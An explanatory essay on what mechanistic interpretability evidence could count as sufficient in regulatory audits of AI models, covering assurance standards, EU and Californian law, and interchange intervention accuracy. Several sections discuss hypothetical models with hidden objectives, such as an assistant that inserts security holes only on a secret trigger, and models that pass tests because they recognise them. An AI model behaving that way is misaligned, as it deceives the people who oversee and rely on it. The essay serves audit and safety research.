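# What Mechanistic Evidence Could Count as Sufficient in a Regulatory Audit of an AI Model

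## What an audit must establish, and what the inside of a model can show

In a regulatory audit of an AI model, an auditor checks whether a stated claim about the model is true, so that a regulator or the public can rely on the answer. Auditors mostly use behavioural evidence, which they gather by running the model on chosen inputs and studying its outputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine learning, try to work out which computation a trained network performs. They measure the numbers the network computes between input and output, change some of them, and observe the effect. Their findings are mechanistic evidence, or internal evidence for short, and some researchers now want developers to file such findings with regulators.

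Evidence from inside a model is attractive because nobody can look up in the source code why the model refused a loan or answered a question as it did. A modern language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which an automatic training process sets. No engineer writes the rules that the finished model follows. Whether internal evidence could be enough to support an audit conclusion is harder to say, and depends partly on what auditors mean by "enough".

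### Claim, criterion, evidence, conclusion

A supplier might sell hospitals a system for ranking emergency patients and claim that it puts at least 95 percent of heart attack patients in the top urgency class. The criterion is the benchmark for judging the claim, here the 95 percent figure and a definition of who counts as a heart attack patient. The evidence is whatever information the auditor uses, such as test results, training records and interviews with staff. The conclusion is the auditor's written opinion on whether the system meets the criterion.

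This vocabulary comes from accountancy. ISAE 3000 is the international standard for audits of matters other than past financial statements, which makes it the natural template for an audit of a model. The wording here follows a national edition, the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022). Under the standard, an auditor can offer reasonable or limited assurance. Reasonable assurance is a positive opinion backed by enough work to reduce the risk of error to an acceptably low level. Limited assurance involves less work and more risk, and the auditor states only whether they found anything to suggest that the claim is materially wrong. A developer's report that its testers found no dangerous behaviour resembles limited assurance.

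The "risk of error" is the risk that the auditor reaches an inappropriate conclusion when the claim is materially wrong, meaning wrong by enough to matter to the people relying on it. It does not include the risk of failing a sound model. For a test of an AI model, the relevant error rate is therefore how often the test would pass a model that has the fault. Auditors cannot estimate that rate from models that lack the fault.

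An auditor who cannot get the expected evidence must extend the work or try another procedure. If neither is feasible, the auditor cannot form a conclusion, even if nothing suspicious has turned up, because finding nothing supports an opinion only if the search was good enough.

### Quantity on one side, relevance and reliability on the other

ISA 500, the corresponding standard for financial audits, distinguishes between the sufficiency and appropriateness of evidence. The FRC, the British audit regulator, defines sufficiency on its website as the quantity of evidence and appropriateness as its quality, meaning its relevance to the conclusion and its reliability. ISAE 3000 makes the same distinction. Auditors need more evidence when the risk of misstatement is high and less when each item is good, but more evidence may not make up for poor quality. For example, fifty thousand test cases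 drawn only from adults have little relevance to a claim about how the triage system treats children, and they are also less reliable if the supplier picked them.

Outside accountancy, people use "sufficient evidence" to cover both quantity and quality. They mean enough relevant and reliable evidence to support a stated conclusion at a stated tolerance for error. This wider sense is the useful one for AI models because a laboratory can produce a million measurements of a network in an afternoon, so arguments about internal evidence are seldom about quantity.

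ISAE 3000 gives some rules of thumb for judging the reliability of evidence, and warns that each has exceptions. Evidence from outside the audited organisation is more reliable than evidence from within it, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained by inference or by asking people. Consistent findings from different sources, or of different kinds, give more assurance than the same items considered individually. If findings conflict, the auditor has to find out why. By these rules, a developer's study of its own model's activations is relatively weak evidence, but it becomes stronger if the auditor can rerun the measurement. The rule about different kinds of evidence is probably the best argument accountancy offers for using evidence from inside a model, which could corroborate output tests or reveal problems with them without having to be sufficient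 on its own.

Few auditors could carry out such measurements themselves, so they would rely on a specialist. ISAE 3000 allows this, but the auditor must still consider whether the specialist's methods and assumptions are reasonable and generally accepted in the specialist's field. This is a problem for mechanistic interpretability because, as Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, the field has no standardised system for auditing its own experiments and no wide agreement on what a good one looks like.

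The standard sets no numerical threshold for sufficient evidence. It makes sufficiency a matter of professional judgment, in which the auditor considers how serious an error would be, how persuasive the evidence is and what earlier audits found. A numerical threshold is unlikely soon. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes both standards, is revising ISA 500, but it has deliberately kept to principles and avoided rules for particular technologies. The IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) would change the definition of audit evidence and tighten the rules on checking relevance and reliability. Comments close on 15 December 2026, and the IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final text for the last quarter of 2027.

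### What researchers can measure inside a model

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. These intermediate numbers are called activations. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations change with the input, so an auditor would examine the activations to look for what the model is computing about a particular sentence or loan application.

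A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations. Researchers collect activations from, say, a thousand true statements and a thousand false ones, train the probe to tell them apart, and test it on new statements. A high score shows that the information is present at that layer, but not that the model uses it. Lan and colleagues list mistaking this kind of correlation for causation as the standard pitfall of the method.

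Ablation tests use more directly. The researcher removes or overwrites part of the activations and watches what happens to the output. In one common variant, activation patching, the replacement values come from another input. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of" with "Paris", and the same sentence about the Colosseum with "Rome". The researcher runs the Colosseum sentence but pastes in, at one component *k*, the activation from the Eiffel Tower run. With *F* as the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome", the effect of the component is

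Δ(*k*) = *F*(Colosseum sentence with the patch at *k*) − *F*(Colosseum sentence without it).

If *F* rises from −4 to +1, Δ is 5, and the researcher would usually conclude that component *k* helps carry the identity of the landmark. But a different contrasting sentence or a switch from raw scores to probabilities can change which components look important. A patch can also push the network into a state that no ordinary input would produce.

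A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that a researcher believes produces a particular behaviour. Researchers find circuits by repeating interventions like the one above across many components and keeping those with large effects. Large effects alone do not make a good circuit, so this hypothesis needs further testing. One test is minimality, which means that removing any single component from the circuit should make its behaviour match the full model's less well.

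### Four claims an audit may test

The same evidence can be ample for one claim about a model and nearly worthless for another. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) sorts claims by the evidence that fits them. A slightly different division into four groups suits the legal texts.

The easiest claim to establish is that a model has a capability, such as writing a working attack on a known software flaw. One verified success is enough, so an auditor who runs the attack in a sealed test environment and sees it work does not need to know how the network produced it. Seth and Sankarapu therefore rate behavioural evidence as sufficient for this claim and internal evidence as unnecessary. Showing that the model cannot write such an attack is harder, because the testers may have failed to draw out an ability it has.

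An auditor may also want to know what information a model's decisions depend on. A bank could claim that its credit model uses income and repayment history but not the applicant's neighbourhood. The auditor could partly test this claim by changing the postcode on ten thousand applications, holding everything else fixed, and counting how many decisions change. But if the model can reconstruct the neighbourhood from the applicant's employer and the distance to the nearest branch, the decisions may stay the same even if the claim is false. In that case, a probe of the model's internals could show whether it represents the neighbourhood, and an ablation could show whether its decisions depend on that representation.

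Claims about a system's general logic go further, since they describe the procedure it follows as well as the information it uses. For example, an auditor could test a small network that adds two whole numbers from 0 to 99 on all 10,000 possible pairs. Even a perfect result would not show whether the network adds column by column and carries, or has memorised a table, because the two procedures differ only once a number reaches 100. Outputs cannot distinguish procedures that agree on every available input, but an intervention on the carry might. Interchange intervention accuracy, the leading candidate for a numerical criterion, is a natural measure for claims of this kind.

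The last kind of claim is that something is absent, such as a claim that a coding assistant has no hidden objective. A hidden objective is a goal that the model pursues in some circumstances but that does not show in its ordinary behaviour. For example, an assistant might write sound code for everyone except users at one company.

### Why absence is the hardest to show from outputs

When faults occur at random, more testing can show that they are rare. If a model passes all of *n* independent tests, its true failure rate is below roughly 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. Passing three thousand tests therefore puts the rate below about one in a thousand, provided that future inputs resemble the test inputs.

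A hidden objective breaks that proviso. Suppose the assistant inserts a security hole only when a request contains one specific string of twelve letters. There are about 9.5 × 10¹⁶ such strings, so no test programme will find the right one by chance. The model may also be able to tell a test from real use and behave well in tests for that reason. Seth and Sankarapu note that a model that hides the property during evaluation produces the same outputs as a model that never had it.

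Bayes' rule makes the point exact. The odds that the model has a hidden objective, after a clean test record, are

odds after = odds before × P(clean record | hidden objective) / P(clean record | no hidden objective).

If an auditor puts the chance that a model is concealing something at 5 percent, and thinks a concealing model would pass a test nine times in ten while an innocent one would always pass, a pass lowers that chance only to about 4.5 percent. Further tests of the same sort hardly help, because a model that recognises tests passes all of them for the same reason, so the results are not independent. The accountants' warning about quantity and quality applies here too. Questioning a model is also much like questioning a company's management. Under the Indian counterpart of ISA 500, which TaxGuru reproduces, inquiry alone may produce evidence of a misstatement but ordinarily cannot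 give sufficient evidence that there is none.

Internal evidence avoids one part of this difficulty. If a hidden objective has to be somewhere in the weights, a researcher might find it without first guessing the trigger. But the result still depends on the same fraction, and so on how probable a clean internal measurement would be if the objective were there. A probe trained on known cases of deception may well miss a case that the network represents differently. Seth and Sankarapu mark internal evidence as "needed" for absence claims, but hold that mechanistic interpretability is not mature enough to close the gap on its own.

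There are two replies to Seth and Sankarapu's pessimism about outputs. The first is that AI regulators could accept probabilistic evidence from tests, as aviation and medicine do. Seth and Sankarapu answer that physics and chemistry limit how an aircraft or a drug can fail, and that nothing comparable yet limits a frontier model. That seems right for hidden objectives but much less so for ordinary errors, where they too accept behavioural testing as often adequate. The second reply is that a developer could make a different claim, that its monitoring would prevent serious harm even if the model did have a hidden objective. Auditors can test the monitoring by attacking it. This is a reasonable approach, but it bounds the risk only while the monitoring works, and it shows nothing about the model itself.

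### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. These include AI for hiring, credit scoring and policing, listed in Annex III, and AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Before selling such a system, its provider (whoever develops it or has it developed and markets it under their own name) needs a conformity assessment. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, reproduces the definition of this assessment as the process of demonstrating whether the system meets the Act's requirements. For most Annex III systems the provider may do the assessment itself, and in other cases an outside organisation called a notified body does it. The "auditor" in EU law is therefore often the developer, which conflicts with the accountants' preference for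 outside sources.

The provider must also draw up technical documentation. Article 11(1), as amended in July 2026 by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), requires this documentation to demonstrate compliance and give authorities "the necessary information in a clear and comprehensive form" to assess that compliance. This is the closest the Act comes to a general rule on sufficient evidence.

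The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the contents of the file. Point 2(b) covers "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", and point 2(e) covers an assessment of the technical measures that deployers, the organisations using the system, need in order to interpret its outputs. Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) treats these as the places where a provider would file a circuit, and calls mechanistic interpretability the obvious source for such evidence. The text allows that reading but does not require it. Point 2(b) also covers "the design specifications of the system", including the key design choices, the assumptions behind them and what the system is meant to optimise. A provider could describe all of that truthfully without examining the model's activations. A network's algorithm is learned in training, not designed, so it is doubtful whether "general logic"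 in a list of design specifications covers it. Point 2(e) requires an assessment of the measures for interpreting outputs, not an interpretation of the outputs themselves.

The annex also requires the provider to report the metrics it used for accuracy, robustness and compliance with other requirements, with signed and dated test reports (point 2(g)), and to explain why its performance metrics are appropriate for the system (point 4). A provider that relied on an internal metric would presumably have to justify it under point 4. Smaller companies may file a simplified version of the documentation on a form that the Commission is to produce, and notified bodies must accept that form.

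Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14(4)(c) requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system in use to "correctly interpret" its output, taking account of the tools available. Seth and Sankarapu observe that this provision sets no fidelity threshold or method of verification, so a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an input that most affected the output, would technically satisfy it. Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by a deployer's decision based on the output of an Annex III system has a right to obtain "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. The deployer must therefore explain what the decision rests on, often without access to the model's weights.

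Article 55 applies to general-purpose models, such as large language models, that pose systemic risk. Providers must evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks. The article does not mention activations or circuits, though "state of the art" could come to include them. A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, adds some detail. Its safety and security chapter lists loss of control among four risks that every signatory must assess, which makes claims of absence relevant. Signatories also commit to giving evaluation teams adequate access to the model, including activations where appropriate. Those teams may use internal methods, but the code does not require them to or assign a score to the results.

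Access is more restricted for high-risk systems. Under point 4.5 of Annex VII, a notified body may examine the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, after all other reasonable means of checking conformity have proved insufficient. The 2026 amendments gave the Commission's AI Office wider powers over systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. The Office can order companies to "provide access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems" and appoint outside experts and auditors.

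### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, relies on disclosure. Large developers of frontier models must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control. When they release a new model, they must summarise their assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, including certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring.

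An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required safety determinations by third parties, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Seth and Sankarapu describe SB 53 as keeping the claims about catastrophic risk and dropping the "teeth". That description is too strong on penalties, since SB 53 provides for fines of up to one million dollars per violation. It is fair on verification, because a developer must publish its assessment but nobody outside the company has to confirm it. Their proposed standard starts from the wider gap between what such laws presume and what auditors can check.

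### Dates, and the missing number

As of December 2026, much of the European law does not yet apply. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties on high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the regulation did not postpone the obligations on general-purpose models.

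| Provision | Covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Annex IV, Articles 11, 13 and 14 | High-risk systems in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex IV, Articles 11, 13 and 14 | High-risk systems in Annex I products | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | Decisions based on Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 55 | General-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
| SB 53 | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2026 |

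Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply (European Commission, 2025). Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter, so it applies from the Act's general date. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply only from December 2027, so its practical effect before then is open to argument. High-risk systems that reach the market before the new dates come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 in any case.

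These laws use training compute to determine which models they cover. The EU presumes systemic risk when a model's training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and California's definition of a frontier model starts at 10²⁶. No provision described above sets a minimum probe accuracy, a minimum circuit faithfulness or any other numerical threshold for an internal metric. SB 53 requires developers to describe their own thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities, and signatories to the European code likewise define their own levels of risk.

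In Europe, numerical criteria could still come through harmonised standards, which the amended Article 40 requires the Commission to request without undue delay. A provider that follows these technical documents is presumed to have met the law. For now, the available numerical criteria are researchers' proposals, which bind neither developers nor regulators. Mahale proposes a minimum level of agreement among defensible analyses of the same model, and Seth and Sankarapu propose minimum scores for probes and ablations.

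## How interchange intervention accuracy is computed

Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, measures how often a network responds to changes in its internal values the way a simpler algorithm would. To compute it, an auditor needs a written algorithm, a claim about where the network carries out each step, and pairs of inputs. The result is a number between 0 and 1, so a regulator could in principle set a minimum.

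### The algorithm and the swap

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that determines its value from the values of others. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models to compare them. The network's variables are its activations, and its rules come from its weights. The algorithm has far fewer variables, and each one has a meaning that a person can understand.

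Their worked example is the hierarchical equality task, which psychologists use to test reasoning about relations. The input is four objects, and the correct answer is the truth value of

(x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄).

The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" if only one pair matches. The obvious algorithm computes two intermediate variables, *L* for whether the left-hand pair matches and *R* for whether the right-hand pair matches, and outputs "true" when *L* and *R* are the same. A network could get every answer right without computing either variable.

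An interchange intervention tests whether the network computes these variables. The researcher picks two inputs, called the base and the source, and runs the source to get its value for one variable. They then run the base but force that variable to take the source's value. Suppose the base is (A, A, B, C) and the source is (D, E, F, F). In the base, *L* is true and *R* is false. In the source, *L* is false and *R* is true. The answer for each input is therefore "false". Putting the source's *L* into the base makes both variables false, which changes the algorithm's answer to "true". Neither input gives that answer by itself, so the network cannot get it by carrying over the source's final answer.

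### The alignment map

To make the same swap in the network, the researcher has to say which activations hold *L*. The researcher does this with an alignment map, which gives each variable of the algorithm a location in the activations and translates the numbers there into values of the variable.

The location need not be a neuron or a group of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show why with a tiny network that computes "p and q" using two hidden neurons:

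h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network answers "true" when h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8, which is correct for all four inputs. We can test the natural guess that h₁ holds p and h₂ holds q with the base p = 0, q = 1 and the source p = 1, q = 1. If the guess is right, replacing the base's h₁ with the source's should give "true". But the source's h₁ is 0.60 and the base's h₂ is 0.94, which add up to 1.54, so the network answers "false".

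The guess is wrong because the weights rotate the two inputs by 20 degrees. If the researcher rotates the activations back before the swap, the first coordinate is exactly p, the second is exactly q, and every swap gives the predicted answer. The wrong map is hard to spot from its score because it agrees with the algorithm on the other 15 of the 16 possible base-source pairs for p, which gives it an IIA of 0.94.

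### The formula

Write Alg(*b*, *s*) for the algorithm's output on base *b* when one variable takes its value from source *s*. Write Net(*b*, *s*) for the network's output when the matching activations come from *s*. Over *n* pairs,

IIA = (1/*n*) × Σ 1[Net(*bᵢ*, *sᵢ*) = Alg(*bᵢ*, *sᵢ*)],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they do not. The table gives five swaps of *L*, with invented outputs for the network.

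| Base | Source | Algorithm before swap | Algorithm after swap | Network after swap | Agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A, B, C) | (D, E, F, F) | false | true | true | yes |
| (A, A, B, B) | (D, E, F, F) | true | false | false | yes |
| (A, B, C, C) | (D, D, E, F) | false | true | false | no |
| (A, A, B, C) | (D, D, E, F) | false | false | false | yes |
| (A, B, C, D) | (E, F, G, G) | true | true | true | yes |

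The network agrees with the algorithm in four cases out of five, so its IIA is 0.80. With only three kinds of object, there are 3⁴ = 81 inputs and 81² = 6,561 base-source pairs for each variable, so a researcher can test them all. Most real tasks have far too many inputs for that, so researchers sample. *Causal Abstraction* therefore defines IIA generally as an expected value over a stated probability distribution of swaps. If the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy, so an auditor should check that the sample is not padded with such pairs.

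The formula compares only final outputs. Muratore and Mathis (2026) point out in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that it does not measure the inner workings of the algorithm. Two different algorithms that predict the same output for every tested swap will get the same score.

### Distributed alignment search

Before 2023, researchers looked for alignment maps by trying one group of neurons after another, which takes too long in a large network and misses rotated variables like those above. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns the rotation instead. It works as follows:

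1. The researcher chooses a layer and decides how many coordinates, *k*, the variable will occupy. The network and the algorithm stay fixed from here on.
2. For each training pair, a matrix *R* rotates the base's activations *h_b* and the source's activations *h_s*. The source's first *k* coordinates replace the base's, and the inverse rotation turns the result back into ordinary activations.
3. The network finishes its computation from the altered activations. A loss function measures how far its output is from the algorithm's prediction, and gradient descent adjusts *R* to reduce the loss.
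4. When training ends, the researcher fixes *R* and computes IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

The swap in the second step is

*h*_new = *R*⁻¹[*M R h_s* + (*I* − *M*) *R h_b*],

where *M* keeps the first *k* coordinates and sets the rest to zero, and *I* is the identity matrix.

The fourth step is important for an audit because a score on the training pairs is likely to be too high. In a model with 4,096 activations per position, *R* has about 16.8 million entries, and training adjusts them to raise the same quantity that the researcher will report.

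### Sampling error

If the network agrees with the algorithm on 930 of 1,000 held-out pairs, the IIA is 0.93, but a different thousand would give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. With *p* as the observed share and *z* = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, its limits are

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

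which here gives 0.912 to 0.944. An auditor who needed an IIA of at least 0.95 could reject the claim on this evidence, and one who needed 0.90 could accept it.

The interval applies only to the distribution from which the researcher drew the pairs. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, shows how much this can matter with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The "algorithm" was a pruned copy of the network that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The IIA was 0.990 when each of those units had a 10 percent chance of being swapped, and 0.689 when the chance was 50 percent. Both figures are correct, so a regulator that set a minimum IIA without specifying the swaps would let the developer choose which figure to report.

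An average IIA can also hide which inputs the failures occur on. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained a small language model to compute "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃" and found a location that seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of about 0.78. The location did well on inputs where "o₁ and o₂" was false. On those inputs the answer is o₃, so a feature that tracks only o₃ always matches the final answer. In a credit model, an IIA of 0.93 could likewise mean that a few swaps fail for every kind of applicant, or that nearly all swaps fail for the self-employed. The auditor would need a separate score for each kind of applicant to know which.

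If none of *n* independent swaps fails, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate *f* is about 3/*n*, the same as for *n* output tests with no failures. The bound comes from solving (1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05 for *f*.

The upper bound on the success rate depends on how many trials are independent. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026), a study of a model that handles both images and text, records 384 interventions, none of which produced the predicted output. The interventions were repeated on only 16 pairs of inputs, and the study warns against treating them as 384 separate problems. If all 384 were independent, the upper bound would be about 0.8 percent. With 16 independent trials, the exact upper bound is 17 percent.

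The ordinary interval also assumes that the researcher fixed the number of pairs in advance and tested one alignment map. If an analyst tries 20 maps, each with a true IIA of 0.90, on 200 fresh pairs apiece, the best will typically score about 0.94 by luck. The analyst can correct for this by testing the best map again on new pairs or, as Asiaee recommends, by dividing the permitted error among the candidates, so that each of the 20 gets a 99.75 percent interval. Asiaee also gives intervals that, unlike the Wilson interval, remain valid if the analyst checks the results repeatedly and stops when they look good enough.

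### What a method that does nothing scores

In the last two rows of the table above, the swap should leave the answer unchanged. A method that changed nothing would get both right and score 0.40 on the five pairs. If the swap should change the output in only 40 percent of pairs, the same method would score 0.60 on a model that solves the task. An IIA is hard to interpret without this null baseline.

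The baseline depends on the task and the sampling. With three kinds of object and every pair of inputs tested, swapping *L* should change the answer in 2,916 of the 6,561 cases, so making no swap scores 0.56. In the "p and q" network, making no swap scores 0.75, which makes the wrong map's 0.94 less impressive.

The simplest correction is to report accuracy separately for the pairs in which the output should change. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 pairs behind the score of 0.93 are of this kind, and the network is right on all the others. Then it is right on 330 of the 400, or 82.5 percent. That figure is more informative about the alignment map than 0.93, though it comes from fewer pairs and has a wider interval of 0.785 to 0.859.

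### The first results, in 2023

Geiger, Wu and colleagues first tried the method on a three-layer network that solved the hierarchical equality task perfectly. For the algorithm with both *L* and *R*, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer. The best groups of neurons from a brute-force search reached 0.60, and the closest neuron-by-neuron version of the learned rotation reached 0.73. A rival algorithm, in which the network only remembers the first object, never scored above 0.55. These contrasts are more persuasive than the perfect score because the same search could have raised the rival's score but didn't. However, the published figures are for the best of three runs, measured on training data. An auditor would want scores from all three runs on the 19,200 test pairs the researchers also generated.

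They also tested BERT, an early language model, on whether one sentence follows from another. DAS found an alignment with an IIA of 1.00 for a variable recording whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". A second search inside the aligned part of the network then split it almost perfectly into the identities of the two words. The perfect IIA therefore hadn't established which variable the researchers had found, because the entailment relation could be derived from the word identities stored there.

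Later that year, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion weights. Their version, Boundless DAS, learns the number of coordinates as well as the rotation. The prompt gave Alpaca a price range and an amount, and told it to say yes only if the amount fell within the range. Alpaca was right 85 percent of the time. The researchers compared four algorithms that would all solve the task:

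| Variables in the algorithm | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the amount above the lower limit? | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Is it above the lower limit? Is it below the upper limit? | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The range as a single unit | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

Random rotations score higher for the last two because those swaps flip the answer less often. The gap between good and bad algorithms is therefore wider relative to these baselines than in the raw scores, because 0.90 is 0.40 above its baseline, while 0.72 is only 0.12 above. The figures come from 1,000 held-out examples, but each is the best result across several layers, positions and runs, so they are probably slightly too high.

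Wu and colleagues also tested whether the alignment would transfer. They trained it on a range of $5.49 to $8.49, then tested it on a range of $2.51 to $5.51, and IIA went from 0.94 to 0.95. As a control, they ran the search on an untrained network of the same design. IIA for this control reached 0.69 in some places, about what a method that always gave the most common answer would score, and fell to zero in the transfer tests. For an auditor, a transfer test like this is probably more useful than a larger sample of the original task, because it tests the alignment on inputs it could not have been fitted to.

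### What researchers use it for now

In 2025 and 2026, researchers have mostly used DAS to study how language models perform small, well-defined tasks. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) applies it to how models keep track of pronouns, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) to how Llama does sums with cyclic concepts such as days of the week. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) looks for shared grammar across languages. Instead of IIA, it measures how much the probability of the source's answer rises relative to how much the probability of the base's answer falls. Researchers have also turned the swap test into a training objective, as *CAuSE* (2025) does to explain classifiers that take several kinds of input.

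Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, asked Qwen2.5-7B for the larger of two numbers. When they pasted activations from the pair (60, 10) into a run on (3, 10), a successful swap made the model answer 3. The model was passing along the position of the larger number, which was first in (60, 10), so it gave the first number in the new pair. An auditor who had hypothesized that it passes along the number itself would have predicted 60 and recorded a failure.

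A low IIA is harder to interpret than a high one. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) looked for the carry in multi-digit addition in two versions of Olmo-3-7B. Probes could read the carry from the activations, but when Boundless DAS swapped it, the two versions gave the predicted answer in only 1.6 percent and 12.5 percent of 64 held-out pairs. The models may not use the carry as the school method does, they may store it in a form that a rotation cannot isolate, or the search may have been in the wrong place. Dalton's experiments do not distinguish these explanations. In an audit, a low IIA would therefore leave the claim unsupported without proving it false.

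All of this work requires someone to write down the algorithm, which is easy for addition and much harder for deciding whether to refuse a request. Muratore and Mathis relax this requirement. The investigator lists the possible answers and states how a swap should change them, and the rest comes from the model's own outputs. For a multiple-choice question, the rule might be that the base should take on the position of the source's answer. This makes the test easier to set up, but the investigator must still know which answers the variable governs.

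### Rival scores

Several other scores measure how much a set of components contributes to a behaviour, without testing an algorithm. The simplest is recovery, which expresses a patch's effect as a fraction of the full difference between two inputs. In the earlier example, patching one component raised the model's preference for "Paris" over "Rome" from −4 to +1. If the preference is +6 on the Eiffel Tower sentence, the patch recovers 5 of the 10 points, or 0.50. Asiaee computed average recovery for circuits in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on a task of naming the right person in a sentence. A circuit of three attention heads (components that move information between words) scored 0.964, and one of thirteen heads scored 0.972. Both scores are high, but they do not show what either circuit computes.

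Circuit faithfulness is a similar ratio for a whole circuit. The researcher ablates everything outside the circuit and measures how much of the model's behaviour survives:

circuit faithfulness = [*F*(circuit) − *F*(nothing)] / [*F*(model) − *F*(nothing)],

where *F* is a behavioural score such as the preference for "Paris", and *F*(nothing) is its value when the researcher ablates every component. A result of 1 means that the circuit alone matches the full model. This is narrower than faithfulness in the general sense, which concerns whether an explanation describes the computation accurately.

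Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are two scores with the same purpose. Suppose the full model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.90, the circuit alone gives it 0.80, and the model without the circuit gives it 0.30. Sufficiency is the drop in probability from keeping only the circuit, 0.10, and a small value is good. Comprehensiveness is the drop from removing the circuit, 0.60, and a large value is good. Some researchers instead report sufficiency as the share of performance that the circuit retains, so that a large value is good, and a filing therefore has to state the formula. Under either formula, the sufficiency score doesn't measure whether the audit evidence is sufficient. Comprehensiveness can mislead when a network has two routes to the same answer, because removing one of them reduces performance only slightly, even if the model normally relies on it.

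## What a perfect score does not prove

Several results published since 2023 show that a network may not run the proposed algorithm even when a developer reports an IIA of 1.00 on fresh pairs of inputs, far above the null baseline. The score depends on the alignment map as well as the network, and a flexible enough map can itself perform a computation that the network never performs.

### Any network, any algorithm

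The most general result comes from Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If researchers may use any one-to-one alignment map, they can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm that solves it, with a perfect IIA. The theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that someone could in principle list them one by one. This is true of text and of digital images.
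2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that this almost always holds for transformers, the usual design for language models, when their weights are random and their activations are exact real numbers.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activations that lead to it without a tie. Some language models could fail this condition in theory, but in practice they seem able to produce all their outputs.
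4. The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

A large language model that is good at a task plausibly meets all five, apart from the rounding of its activations.

The proof builds the algorithm into the map. At any one layer, only countably many activations can arise from actual inputs and swaps between them, but each coordinate can take uncountably many values. The map can therefore encode each activation so that any single coordinate identifies the whole input. After a swap, any coordinate that was moved identifies the whole source input, and any coordinate left in place identifies the whole base input.

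In the hierarchical equality task, with (A, A, B, C) as the base and (D, E, F, F) as the source, swapping *L* creates a code with one coordinate from the source and the rest from the base. No ordinary input has that code, so the map's builder can choose which activation it stands for. After this swap the algorithm outputs "true", so the builder chooses an activation from which the network also outputs "true". Uncountably many activations qualify, so the builder never has to use the same one twice. Repeating the construction layer by layer gives an IIA of exactly 1.00, but the builder compared the left-hand pair with the right-hand pair when writing the map, and the network may never have done so.

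### Perfect scores on random networks

The theorem alone might not worry an auditor, because a map that exists in theory may be impossible to find, and computers store rounded numbers. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to train such maps, replacing the rotation in distributed alignment search (DAS) with a reversible neural network, which can turn altered codes back into activations.

The first experiment used a three-layer network that solved the equality task with over 99 percent accuracy. When the map was a rotation, IIA for the algorithm with *L* and *R* fell substantially in the third layer, which suggested that the two variables were easiest to find early in the network. When the map was a ten-layer reversible network, that pattern disappeared, and IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps still reached an IIA of over 0.80 on untrained networks with random weights.

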